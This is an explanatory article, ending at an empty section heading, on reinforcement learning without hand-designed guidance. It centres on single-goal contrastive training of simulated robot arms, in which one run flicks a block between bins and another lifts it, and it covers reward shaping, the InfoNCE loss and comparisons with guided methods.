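# Unexpected strategies in reinforcement learning without hand-designed guidance

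## What guidance is and what remains when it is removed

*A Single Goal Is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2025) describes two training runs of the same program on a simulated task in which a robot arm must move a block from one bin to another. The researchers gave the program one observation of the block in its final place, without prescribing a method or providing a score, recorded example or intermediate target. One run produced a controller that pushes the block against the wall of its bin and flicks it across. The other produced a controller that grasps the block, lifts it and drops it gently into place.

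Both controllers came from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions produce a result that people want. Practitioners usually help the program by adding scores for partial progress, recordings of the task done well, easier practice tasks and other aids fitted to the task. This help is called scaffolding. When researchers remove it, many programs never succeed even once, but some still solve the task, occasionally by a method that nobody planned.

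### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

The agent is the learner, and the environment is everything it interacts with. The state is a description of the environment at one moment; in the bin task, it would include the positions of the gripper and the block. An action is anything the agent can do next, such as moving the gripper slightly or closing it. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. An episode is one attempt at the task. When it ends, the simulator returns the arm and block to a starting state and another episode begins.

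After each action the environment returns a number, the reward. The agent's objective is the total over time, not the next reward alone, and most methods shrink rewards that arrive later by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The quantity to maximise is then

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward for the next action, R₂ the reward for the one after, and so on. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later than another counts for about 37% as much. With γ = 0.9 it counts for almost nothing, so the choice of γ already settles how far ahead it pays the agent to look.

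A value function gives the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from a state if it follows a particular policy. The state of holding a block above the correct bin has a high value even before any reward arrives, because success is close. The environment supplies rewards directly, but the agent must estimate values from experience, and much of the work in reinforcement learning goes into those estimates. In a common design, one network (the actor) chooses actions and a second (the critic) scores them. Training alternates between collecting episodes, correcting the critic and adjusting the actor towards actions that the critic scores highly.

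The networks start from random numbers, and the agent usually picks its actions partly at random. A number called the seed determines both, and the two block-moving runs differed only in their seeds.

### Why random trial and error is not enough

A sparse reward is one that arrives only on success, so an agent cannot learn from it until it first succeeds. Suppose a task requires ten correct choices in a row, with four options each, and rewards only the complete sequence. An agent choosing at random succeeds on average once in 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) attempts. With twenty choices, it succeeds less than once in a trillion attempts. Until the first success, every attempt scores zero, so the agent has no basis for preferring an attempt with nine correct choices to one with none.

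Real control tasks are usually harder than this arithmetic implies, because a robot arm chooses among continuous movements over a hundred steps or more. Liu and colleagues measured the difficulty of their own tasks by running a random policy. They saw no successes in 600,000 episodes of each of three robot-arm tasks or in 400,000 episodes of a maze task.

An agent has to try new actions to find better strategies, but it also has to use what it has already learned. Balancing the two is called the exploration problem. The simplest approach, adding random noise to the agent's actions, mostly produces small variations on what the agent already does.

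*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) introduced a cleverer remedy that reuses failures by storing a second copy of each attempt with a different goal. If a robot arm was supposed to push a block to one spot but pushed it to another, the second copy records the spot where the block ended up as the goal, so the failure becomes a successful example of pushing the block there. With this change, a robot arm learned to push, slide, and pick and place objects from a reward that only distinguished success from failure, while the unmodified algorithm failed to learn these tasks.

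*Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) illustrates the limits of relabelling and how much human help can add. A robot arm had to stack blocks and earned a reward only if every block was within 5 cm, the size of one block, of its target. With three blocks, the success rate was 0% for hindsight replay alone, 1% for imitation of recorded demonstrations alone, and 99% for a method that combined the demonstrations with reinforcement learning. (Each figure is the median, across seeds, of a run's best success rate.) With four blocks, the combined method's success rate fell to 1%. Starting some episodes from states in the demonstrations raised it to 54%. Without those starts, a reward that instead rose with each correctly placed block raised it to 91%. Differences this large explain why guidance is the norm.

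### Kinds of scaffolding

Six kinds recur in the literature. The examples all use the bin task.

- A dense reward scores partial progress: the agent earns more as the block gets nearer to the target bin.
- A demonstration is a recorded example of the task being done: a person steers the arm through a grasp and a lift, and the agent trains on the recording.
- A curriculum orders training from easier to harder: the block starts beside the target, then farther off, then in the other bin.
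- Subgoals are intermediate states to reach on the way: first "gripper on block", then "block in the air".
- A distance threshold defines success as coming close enough: the block counts as delivered within 5 cm of its target.
- Chosen starting states let the agent begin partway through: some episodes open with the block already in the gripper.

Each of these takes somebody's time and knowledge. A dense reward needs repeated tuning, since the designer has to guess which measurements indicate progress, watch how the agent responds and adjust them. Demonstrations need a skilled operator and a way to record the movements. To write a curriculum or a list of subgoals, a person must already know roughly how the task breaks down, which they may not know for a new problem. Liu and colleagues give the example of a chemist who wants one particular molecule and would first have to name several easier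 ones. Even a distance threshold, which looks simple, requires a sensible measure of distance. Chosen starting states require a simulator that can place objects anywhere, including in mid-air, which is impossible on a laboratory bench.

The other drawback of guidance is that it tends to favor a particular solution. A reward for the height of the block encourages lifting but not flicking. A recorded grasp biases the policy towards grasping, and an agent that flicks the block never reaches a subgoal in which the gripper holds it. Starting half the episodes with the block in the gripper makes lifting quick to discover but doesn't make flicking any easier to find. A distance threshold steers the agent least because it specifies only the end state. Guidance makes other solutions less likely but doesn't rule them out, since a policy that began from demonstrations can drift away from them if something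 else scores better.

Guidance is often meant to produce a particular solution, and *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) describes carefully tuning the reward for this purpose as the common practice in control. *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) notes that an agent given too little reward learns slowly or not at all, but that with too much, the reward function may already specify the behaviour.

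### Reward shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Adding extra rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that must travel along a short row of positions to a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back still gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, enough of these round trips earn more than any fixed reward for reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a real precedent from Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who reported in 1998 that they had rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for heading towards its goal without punishing it for heading away, and that it rode in circles with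 a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The classic answer comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Assign every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and let the extra reward for moving from s to a new state s′ be

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The same policies are optimal with or without this addition. In the bicycle example, the potentials along the road could be 0, 3, 6 and 9. A forward move still earns an extra 3, but a backward move now loses an extra 3, so the total reward for a round trip is −2, as it was before shaping.

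The proof uses Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Substituting the shaped reward into the equation that defines Q gives a new value Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) does not depend on the action, every action available in a state loses the same amount, and the best action remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward, except rescaling all rewards by a positive factor, may make a worse policy optimal.

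The guarantee covers only the best policy, but training has a finite budget and often stops at a policy that is merely good. If flicking and lifting score nearly alike, the potential can still determine which one the agent finds first. Choosing a potential also takes knowledge. The ideal one, as Klassen points out, is the optimal value function, and a designer who already had that would have little need to train the agent. Practitioners have not relied much on the theorem either. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics used simpler shaping that lacks the guarantee.

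### What people still supply

Training described as "without guidance" almost always still involves people. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) defines autonomy as a robot's capacity to perceive and to pursue its objectives without direct external guidance, particularly from human operators. This definition describes a robot in operation, and a robot that operates without human control may still owe every movement to scaffolding used in its training. The textbook also notes that in classical automation engineers design the workspace together with the robot, so much of a welding line's intelligence is in the factory layout. Training environments can also contain human design. The 2017 locomotion work used a deliberately simple reward and instead varied the terrain, which people still chose. Its simulated bodies learned to jump, crouch and turn.

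For any result, it helps to ask what the researchers removed and what they still supplied. What they still supply is mostly the goal, the state description, the simulator, the test of success and the starting states, all of which carry information. A state description that lists the block's coordinates already separates the block from the background, which an agent working from camera images would have to learn to do. The simulator's physics determines whether a flicked block flies or stops.

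Published comparisons tend to use a shorter checklist. Liu and colleagues compare methods by whether they need a set of training goals, a dense reward or a distance threshold. Their own method needs none of the three, and aims every training episode at one final, difficult goal. This reduces human guidance, but people still chose the goal observation and the simulated world, and wrote a success test, which here is used to measure the agent and not to train it.

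Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, removed different forms of guidance: demonstrations, curricula and task-specific rewards. Their robot arm trains from a wide range of starting states generated by a program. The reward uses the same formula for every task, but it is still dense and includes terms for bringing the object near its goal and the gripper near the object. The user also specifies the object to move, its goal positions and the robot's workspace.

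The table compares these two approaches with two others in their typical form. In self-play, agents learn by playing against copies or past versions of themselves. The language-model row covers reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

| Approach | Removed | Goal and success test still supplied | World and state description still supplied | Starting states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
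| Single-goal training (Liu and colleagues) | Rewards, demonstrations, subgoals, easier training goals | One observation of the finished state; a success test for evaluation only | Simulator and state variables | The task's ordinary starts |
| Varied starting states (Yin and colleagues) | Demonstrations, curricula, task-specific rewards | Goal positions for a named object; a shared reward with distance and reach terms | Simulator, object poses, workspace | Generated by program, including held objects and near-finished assemblies |
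| Self-play | Human example games, hand-built opponents | Rules for winning and losing | Game rules or a simulated arena | Opening position or sampled layouts |
| Language-model training | Human-written worked solutions in the reinforcement learning stage | Problems and an automatic answer checker | A model already trained on human text | The chosen set of problems |

The rows do not fall on a single scale from more guidance to less. A model trained on a large body of human writing starts with far more information from people than a robot arm given one goal observation, even if neither is ever shown a worked solution to its task.

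The word "unexpected" also needs care, because it describes the observer's forecast as well as the behaviour. Liu and colleagues say they had expected single-goal training to work poorly, because the critic's estimates for a goal the agent had never reached would be meaningless and nothing in the method appeared to drive exploration. They had expected a curriculum that included easy goals to do much better. They were surprised, first of all, that the agent learned anything. Surprise at how it moved the block is separate, and weaker unless somebody had predicted another method beforehand. An engineer who knew how the simulated block slides and how the bin wall stops it might have considered flicking a possible method from the start.

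## How an agent can train on one goal and no reward

The program that learned to flick the block in one run and lift it in another uses a slightly modified version of contrastive reinforcement learning. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) developed this method in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* for agents that have to reach many different goals. Such an agent uses a goal-conditioned policy, written π(a | s, g), which is a network that takes the current state s and a desired state g and gives the probability of choosing each action a. The same network can be used for different target positions of the block, depending on g.

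A critic normally estimates how much reward will follow an action, but in contrastive reinforcement learning it estimates which states will follow. This critic can train without any reward because the agent's own records include the states that followed each action.

### The objective

Liu and colleagues state the agent's task in terms of the discounted state occupancy measure, which is roughly the share of its time that the agent spends in a given state, with early steps counting for more. For a state f it is

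ρ(f) = (1 − γ) × [p₀(f) + γp₁(f) + γ²p₂(f) + …]

where pₜ(f) is the probability that the agent is in state f at step t, and γ is the discount factor, 0.99 in their experiments. The factor (1 − γ) makes the values for all states add up to 1, so ρ is a probability distribution. To draw a state from it, pick a step number at random, giving step t the probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, and look up where the agent was at that step. This rule for picking the step is called a geometric distribution. With γ = 0.99, half of the draws fall within the first 69 steps.

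The objective is to find the policy with the largest ρ(g), where g is the goal. If the agent arrives at the goal at step 50 and stays there, ρ(g) is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. If it arrives at step 100 and stays, ρ(g) is about 0.37. If it arrives at step 50 but leaves after a single step, ρ(g) is only about 0.006. Arriving early increases ρ(g), and staying increases it far more. The formula does not include the route, so a flick and a careful lift are equally good if they reach the goal state at the same step and remain there.

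Positions in the simulator are continuous, so the chance of hitting one exact position is zero. pₜ is therefore a probability density, which measures how likely the agent is to be very near a state.

Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the occupancy measure at the goal is also a value function. If every action earned a reward of (1 − γ) times the probability of being at the goal one step later, the expected discounted total reward after taking action a in state s would equal that measure for an agent starting with s and a. Estimating how likely the goal is to follow an action is therefore the same as estimating the action's value, and any statistical method for estimating probabilities can do it.

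### One round of training

The critic consists of two networks. The first, φ (phi), turns a state and an action into a list of 64 numbers, and the second, ψ (psi), turns a state into another list of 64. These lists are the representations. To score a state s, an action a and a possible later state f, the critic multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the products, which gives the inner product φ(s, a)·ψ(f).

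Training repeats six steps.

1. The agent runs one episode, with the final goal g as the policy's input throughout. An episode of a robot-arm task lasts 125 steps.
2. The program adds the episode to the replay buffer, a store of up to a million past steps. The first 10,000 steps come from random actions.
3. From the buffer, the program samples a state and the action that the agent took there, and then a later state from the same episode. It picks the gap between them from the geometric distribution.
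4. It draws negatives, which are later states that belong to other state-action pairs. In practice it samples a batch of 256 pairs and shuffles their later states.
5. It adjusts φ and ψ so that the true later state scores higher than the negatives.
6. It adjusts the actor towards actions with higher scores.

Step 5 uses the InfoNCE loss, whose name comes from noise-contrastive estimation, a family of methods that learn by separating real examples from random ones. Let z₁ be the score of the true later state and z₂ to zₙ the scores of the negatives. The critic gives the true state the probability

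p = exp(z₁) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

and training pushes log p upwards. With one true state that scores 2 and two negatives that score 0, p is e²/(e² + 2), or about 0.79. An untrained critic that gave all three the same score would put it at one third.

In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) write out the corrections that follow from a loss of this kind. In the example, φ(s, a) moves towards the representation of the true state with weight 0.21, the probability that the critic failed to give that state, and away from each negative with weight 0.11, the probability that the critic wrongly gave that negative. An example that the critic already classifies almost perfectly barely changes the representations. Real batches are harder, and against 255 negatives that score 0, the true state would need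 a score of nearly 7 to reach the same probability of 0.79.

Adding 5 to all three scores for an action leaves p and the loss unchanged, so the critic could inflate every score for that action, and the actor would then choose it more often for no good reason. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues adopt a penalty from Eysenbach and colleagues, equal to 0.01 times the square of log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)]. The penalty is 0.05 for the scores 2, 0 and 0, and 0.52 for 7, 5 and 5.

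### What the score means

If the critic were ideal, and apart from any constant that is the same for every action, its score would be

φ(s, a)·ψ(f) = log [p(f | s, a) / p(f)]

Here p(f | s, a) is the probability that a later state is f after the agent takes action a in state s, and p(f) is the same probability across the whole buffer. If f is ten times as likely as average, its score is ln 10, or about 2.3. The score is 0 if f is exactly as likely as average, and about −2.3 if it is a tenth as likely.

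The score measures a state's probability relative to its average, so a high score for the goal does not mean that the agent will probably reach it. For example, a state with a probability of 0.5 and an average of 0.05 scores the same as one with a probability of 0.001 and an average of 0.0001. The score can still be used to choose between actions. Because p(f) is the same for all of them, the action with the highest score is the one most likely to lead to f.

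The actor's update in step 6 maximises the average of

φ(s, a)·ψ(f) + αH

over states s and goals f from the buffer, with the action a chosen by the policy. H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, and α is a weight that the program adjusts as it goes. The entropy term keeps some randomness in the agent's behaviour. Bastankhah and colleagues give the best policy for the case of a few separate actions and a fixed weight: each action's probability is proportional to exp(score/α). Suppose one action makes the goal ten times likelier than average and the only other makes it twice as likely. With α = 1 the agent picks the better action 83% of the time, and with α = 0.5 it does so 96% of the time.

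In another version of the method, Bastankhah and colleagues scale every representation to length 1 and reverse the classification, so the critic is given a later state and must identify the state and action that led to it. Park, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, point out that with this reversed loss any leftover constant depends only on the later state, so it cannot distort the choice of action. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, add the losses for both directions and compare representations by distance instead of inner product.

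### Why learning can start before any success

An episode that fails to reach the goal is as good a record as any other of which states follow which actions, so the critic can learn from it. In an early episode of the bin task, for example, the gripper might drift to one side and knock the block a few centimetres without moving it out of its bin. Pairing each of the episode's 125 actions with every state that came after it still gives the critic 7,875 correct examples.

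This reuse of reached states as goals is called hindsight relabelling, and *Hindsight Experience Replay* introduced it as an addition to an ordinary algorithm that learns from rewards. Any state the agent reaches from a given step to the end of the episode can serve as the new goal for that step, according to *GCHR* (2025). The usual recipe, according to *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024), relabels 80% of the trajectories in each training batch and computes a new reward for each. Contrastive reinforcement learning drops the reward calculation and trains its critic entirely on states that were reached. Eysenbach and colleagues describe their paper as showing, roughly, that hindsight relabelling is a reinforcement learning algorithm in its own right.

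Relabelling always gives the agent something to learn from, but it does not guarantee progress. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* argues that relabelling still depends on random exploration to reach the task's real goals, and that the chance of reaching them this way falls exponentially with their distance from the start. An agent could become very good at returning to places near its starting point without ever coming close to the goal. The same objection can be made to contrastive reinforcement learning, because its examples also come only from places the agent has been.

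### One goal for collecting data, many for training the actor

In the original method, the agent collects its data while aiming at a range of goals, often a set that a person has arranged from easy to hard. Liu and colleagues changed only the data collection, giving the policy the final goal in every episode. The critic and actor losses stayed the same.

The name "single-goal" therefore describes step 1 of the loop but not step 6, where the program updates the actor using many goals drawn from later states in the buffer. The actor might train on moving the gripper to a spot it once passed through, or on sliding the block to where it once came to rest, although the agent attempts only the final goal in the simulator. Liu and colleagues call the method a multi-task algorithm for this reason, and they found that the actor performed worse when trained on the final goal alone.

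Researchers have not settled which stored states make the best training goals for the actor. Eysenbach and colleagues compared later states from the same episode with states drawn at random from the buffer. The later states consistently did poorly, perhaps because they are easy to reach from the agent's current state, and random states seemed to do best. Liu and colleagues' formula likewise draws the goal independently of the starting state. But Bortkiewicz and colleagues use later states from the same episode, as do Park and colleagues, and both groups' agents learn.

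Collecting data for one goal also changes what the critic estimates. When the agent pursues many goals, the buffer mixes their episodes, and the critic learns how likely a state is to follow an action, averaged over all those goals. When the agent pursues a single goal g, the critic estimates where the agent ends up while trying to reach g, although the buffer still contains episodes from older versions of the policy. That is the estimate needed for g, but for any other state it only indicates how likely the agent is to get there while trying to reach g.

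Park and colleagues have since relaxed the rule of always aiming at the final goal. On the way to that goal, their agent aims at waypoints that it computes from the learned representations, with no person choosing them. It learned to build towers of up to eight cubes without rewards or demonstrations.

### What "no reward" means

Single-goal training uses no reward, not even a sparse signal from the simulator that an attempt succeeded. Only some of the rival methods train on Liu and colleagues' success test. That test counts an episode as a success if the agent comes close enough to the goal in at least one state, so it is more lenient than the objective, ρ(g), which is large only if the agent stays near the goal.

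The agent still has an objective. If the states are discrete, so that the agent is either exactly at the goal or not, maximising ρ(g) is equivalent to maximising a discounted reward of 1 for every step at the goal and 0 for every other step. An engineer could write that reward in one line. "Without rewards" means that people don't give the program a reward, not that the agent has no goal or chose its own.

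The practical difference is larger in continuous settings. The agent never reaches the exact goal position, so it would never receive a reward for being there, and engineers usually reward it for coming within a threshold distance instead. In contrastive reinforcement learning, the equivalent reward is the probability density of being at the goal at the next step. This reward appears in the proofs, but the program never calculates it, so nobody has to choose a distance measure or a threshold. People still choose γ, which Liu and colleagues treat as part of the problem description.

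### Two reasons to expect failure

Liu and colleagues had doubts about their method's critic estimates and its exploration, and both doubts follow from the training loop. Until the agent reaches the goal, g has never occurred in the buffer as a later state, either as a true example or as a negative. The ideal score for g is the logarithm of a ratio whose numerator and denominator are both zero in the data. The network still produces a score for g, but that score depends on the random starting weights and on how training on other states has changed them.

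Some exploration methods give the agent a bonus reward for reaching unfamiliar states, and others set intermediate goals of increasing difficulty. Single-goal training uses neither, so the agent just tries to reach a goal state it has never visited, with some randomness in its actions.

The existing theory gave little reason to expect success. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that a round of contrastive reinforcement learning cannot make the policy much worse, provided that the states and actions are finite in number, the critic is ideal and a filter removes some of the training examples. The filter discards stretches of experience whose probability would have been very different had the agent been aiming at the state it actually reached. If ε is the relative difference that the filter allows, the expected total can fall by at most 2γε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 this is 198ε, on a total that cannot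 exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if the filter is very strict. Eysenbach and colleagues left the filter out of their main experiments because it could hurt performance. A more basic problem is that a policy that never reaches the goal already has a total of zero, so limiting how much worse it can get does not help it find the goal.

Both doubts were unfounded on the tasks Liu and colleagues tried. Bastankhah and colleagues later traced the exploration to how the representations change during training.

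## What a simulated robot arm learned from a single goal

Liu and colleagues tried single-goal training on three robot-arm tasks and a maze, with five random seeds for each main experiment. The arm tasks come from *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks. The arm works at a table, where it has to move a block from one bin to another, put a lid on a box, or push a peg into a narrow hole. Each action moves the gripper in three dimensions and sets how hard its fingers close. In the maze, the agent steers a point through a spiral.

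Liu and colleagues ran a random policy for 75 million steps on each arm task and 40 million in the maze, without success. The table lists these failures beside the average number of episodes, across seeds, that the single-goal agent needed for its first success.

| Task | Random episodes, all failures | Mean episodes to the agent's first success | The same in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lid on box | 600,000 | 3,197 | 0.4 million |
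| Block between bins | 600,000 | 9,329 | 1.2 million |
| Spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 | 1.2 million |
| Peg in hole | 600,000 | 15,895 | 2.0 million |

If a random policy succeeded more than once in 200,000 episodes on average, it would have less than a 5% chance of failing 600,000 times in a row. Luck might still solve an arm task eventually, but the agent reached its first success in less than a twelfth of 200,000 episodes for the peg and less than a sixtieth for the lid, so it was searching far better than at random even before it first succeeded.

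Reliable success took longer than a first success, which can be a fluke. The agent first got the block into the right bin after fewer episodes than it needed for its first success with the peg, but it became reliable with the peg sooner. It eventually solved all three arm tasks with all five random seeds. Liu and colleagues published most of the success rates as curves, without exact figures.

### From moving the hand to placing the object

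Liu and colleagues saved copies of the networks at regular intervals during training and watched the arm's behaviour under each one. On every arm task, the agent first learned to move its gripper to different places, then to nudge and slide the object, and finally to pick it up and direct it. With the block, its behaviours included opening and closing the gripper, pushing the block, knocking it out of its bin and rolling it from one bin to the other. With the peg, the agent pushed it away, grasped it, knocked it against the box and slid it towards the hole before it managed to insert it.

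The skills emerged in this order partly because of physics. An arm cannot push a block it has not reached or carry one it has not grasped, so any agent that ends up placing objects by hand will probably pass through similar stages. It is more surprising that the agent learned the early skills at all. In the bin task, it could push the block and pick it up before it had ever put the block in the right place, so it could not have learned those skills from success.

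Some of the arm's behaviour had no obvious connection with the goal. It punched the lid, flipping it over, and shoved the block far away in an arbitrary direction. Liu and colleagues call such behaviour "playful", but the training had no phase for play. The policy was given the final goal in every episode, so the arm punched the lid during an attempt to put it on the box. The attempt failed, but the critic could still learn from it how a lid moves when hit.

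Two measurements support the order the researchers saw. On the box task, they changed one coordinate of the starting state by 0.1 and measured how far the representation φ moved. φ responded more to the lid's position along the table early in training and more to its height later, which is consistent with the agent learning to slide the lid before learning to lift it. On the peg task, they took one episode from each of the first ten saved copies of the agent, which were about 3,300 episodes apart, and compressed the states and actions into two dimensions. Episodes from the second, third and fourth copies tended to lie apart, while those from the eighth, ninth and tenth overlapped. At that spacing, the average first success falls near the fifth copy, so the agent's behaviour seems to have varied most before it succeeded and settled down afterwards, although one episode per copy is very little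 evidence.

To track exploration over whole training runs, Liu and colleagues laid a grid over the table and counted the cells that the object had visited so far. The count grew more slowly once the agent succeeded often, which they interpret as a shift from exploring to using what it had learned. The count would also flatten if the object ran out of new cells to visit, but their interpretation fits the timing better. The curves levelled off early for the lid and the peg, where reliable success came early, and only near the end of training for the block. The grid ignores height, so lifting an object straight up adds nothing to the count.

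### Different ways to move the block

The policy from seed 3 consistently pushes the block to the wall and flicks it across, while the one from seed 4 tends to lift it. In a third run, the policy uses either method, depending on whether the block starts near the wall. Liu and colleagues attribute this mixed policy to one seed in their text but to "other seeds" in a caption, so it is unclear what the last two runs did.

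The mixed policy is perhaps the most informative of these, because a single network learned both methods and chose between them to suit the situation. A block that starts beside the wall is already in position for a flick, whereas one in the middle of the bin has to be moved to the wall first. If each run had used only one method, the choice might have depended on which one the agent happened to find first.

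The flick differs from the method the task's designers wrote down, which is better evidence that it was unexpected than the surprise of people who watched a video afterwards. *Meta-World* describes the task as "Grasp the puck from one bin and place it into another bin." (The puck is the block.) Its reward functions for tasks like this one add up separate terms for reaching, grasping and placing. Its success tests, however, typically check only whether the object is within about 5 cm of its target position, so the flick passes.

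The networks may have encoded the wall early in training. Liu and colleagues used a network saved before the first success in the bin task to compute ψ for many positions of the gripper and block. The vectors were longer for positions at the bin's walls and floor than elsewhere. The researchers suspect that such features helped the agent develop its later skills, but they did not connect them to the flick in particular.

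The researchers identified the strategies informally, by watching episodes. They give no rule for telling a flick from a lift, no count of how often each run used each method and no success rate for either one. One simple rule would be to have the simulator record whether both fingers were touching the block when it crossed the wall. Without counts, the researchers' words "consistently" and "tends to" are the only indications of how uniform each run was. Follow-up experiments by Bastankhah and colleagues do not fill this gap, because they used mazes and a disk-stacking puzzle instead of the arm.

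### How the guided methods did

The most direct comparison keeps the algorithm and changes the goals. In each episode, the alternative version is given a goal drawn at random from a set that people prepared, ranging from easy goals to the final one. Liu and colleagues call this version an "oracle" because it has information that the single-goal agent lacks, but it reached the final goal considerably less often on all four tasks. To check that it worked properly, they replaced the hard goal in the maze with an easy one near the start. Both versions then learned to reach the easy goal every time within 500,000 steps.

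This result counts against only one way of using easier goals, which is to keep the same set throughout training and make every goal equally likely. The agent kept spending episodes on easy goals that it might already have mastered, whereas a usual curriculum would move on from them. In *DISCOVER*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) let the agent choose intermediate goals that were achievable, new to it and relevant to the final goal. This solved tasks that earlier exploration methods could not, so easier goals can evidently help if they are chosen well.

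Liu and colleagues also tested the single-goal agent on the graded goals. It reached many of them, most clearly with the lid and the peg, although it had never aimed for them while collecting data.

The remaining comparisons used other algorithms. Three were versions of soft actor-critic, a standard method that maximises reward while keeping the policy somewhat random. The first received a reward of 1 near the goal and 0 elsewhere, the second added hindsight relabelling to the same reward, and the third received a dense reward. A fourth method, reinforcement learning with imagined subgoals, trains an additional policy to propose a state halfway to the goal, then tries to reach both that state and the goal. This fourth method had real success in the maze, but otherwise the four methods rarely reached the goal.

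The sparse-reward failures are no surprise, but the failure with dense rewards is harder to explain because the agent received the rewards that Yu and colleagues had designed for the arm tasks. Its total reward rose during training, so it was learning something. It may have learned to earn the rewards for reaching and grasping without finishing the task, but Liu and colleagues do not describe what it did.

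Other researchers have had more success with the same combination. Yu and colleagues wrote their rewards so that an agent could solve each task separately, and they report that soft actor-critic learned all 50 tasks to some degree. They used three seeds and episodes of 500 steps, four times as long as in the single-goal experiments. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022) reports that soft actor-critic is competitive on most *Meta-World* tasks but needs far more data than the paper's own method on some complex ones, including moving the block between bins and closing the box.

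Soft actor-critic with dense rewards is known to learn slowly on two of the three arm tasks. Single-goal training beat it by a wide margin under one set of conditions, but the experiment does not show that dense rewards stop an agent from solving these tasks. The comparison with imagined subgoals has a similar weakness, because that method kept only the latest 100,000 steps of experience while the others kept a million. Liu and colleagues claim only that their method outperformed every alternative they tried, not that it is the best exploration method.

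### Displaced objects and dropped pegs

Late in training, the agent could recover from some of its own mistakes. If it dropped the peg, it lowered the arm and grasped the peg again. Nobody had programmed or rewarded this recovery. The agent's early failures may have provided the practice, since they filled the buffer with examples of what can happen after a peg is dropped or displaced. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that wide exploration produced representations that still work in unusual states, but they did not test this separately.

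The researchers tested how well the policies coped with interference. In some episodes they shifted the lid or the peg by a random distance of up to 5 cm along each of three axes, or almost 9 cm in total. The shift came either at the start of the episode or partway through, at step 20 for the lid and step 50 for the peg. The single-goal agent's success rate stayed high after a shift at the start and held up somewhat less well after a shift partway through. The single-goal agent beat the agent trained on graded goals in three of the four combinations of task and timing.

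That score mixes robustness with general ability. An agent whose success rate fell from 90% to 80% under interference would score higher than one that stayed at 60%, even though the interference affected only the first. The size of each agent's drop measures robustness better, and Liu and colleagues plot success rates with and without the interference so that readers can compare them.

They did not run this test on the bin task, so nobody knows whether the flick is more fragile than the lift. It might be, because a flick depends on where the block touches the wall and how it slides and bounces, while a firm grasp keeps the block under control until the end. The flick might also be less reliable than the lift on a real arm, since all four tasks were simulated and the simulator's friction and contact forces only approximate real ones. Shen, Chuck and colleagues (2026) have since used contrastive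 reinforcement learning on a physical robot that plays air hockey, in *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction*, but nobody has yet tried the flick on a real arm.

### Which parts of the method matter

The agent may have done well on the final goal because its policy had overfitted, specialising in that goal only. If so, training the actor on the final goal alone should help even more. Liu and colleagues tried this on the bin task, with both ways of collecting data.

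| | Actor trains on many goals | Actor trains on the final goal only |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected for the final goal | Best result; the standard method | Worse than the standard method |
| Data collected for graded goals | Worse than the standard method | Slightly better than with many goals |

Specialising the actor hurt the single-goal agent and helped the other agent only slightly, so overfitting does not explain the single-goal agent's advantage. The method apparently needs both a single goal for collecting experience and many goals for learning from it. A plausible reason is that practice at reaching nearby states gives the actor skills it can use on the way to the distant goal. However, the evidence comes from a single task.

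In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the critic's separate networks, φ and ψ, with a single network that takes the state, action and goal together and returns a score. This network can in principle represent more complicated relations, but it has no separate vector for the goal. When they tested it on the block and lid tasks, single-goal training lost its advantage and did worse than training on graded goals.

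In their 2024 preprint, Liu and colleagues concluded that the separate representations drive the exploration, but in the version published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025, they say only that the representations could be important. The weaker claim fits the evidence better. The single-network critic ran out of memory at the usual batch size of 256, so they cut the batch to 32 for both kinds of training. Each true later state then competed with 31 negatives instead of 255, which gave the critic an easier classification problem and less to learn from. Both agents in this experiment used the small batch, so it cannot by itself explain why one did worse than the other, but it could have hurt single-goal training more. The published comparison does not include a run of the standard critic with a batch of 32, which would separate the two explanations.

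In a smaller experiment with three seeds, Liu and colleagues tested whether the representations help with tasks other than the one that produced them. They trained an agent for 15 million steps to put a block in a box, then used its representations to start training on the bin task. The agent learned somewhat faster than one that started from scratch. The earlier training took about as many steps as a full run on the bin task, so it would reduce the total training needed only if the representations were reused for several later tasks.

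### Whether guidance reduced variety

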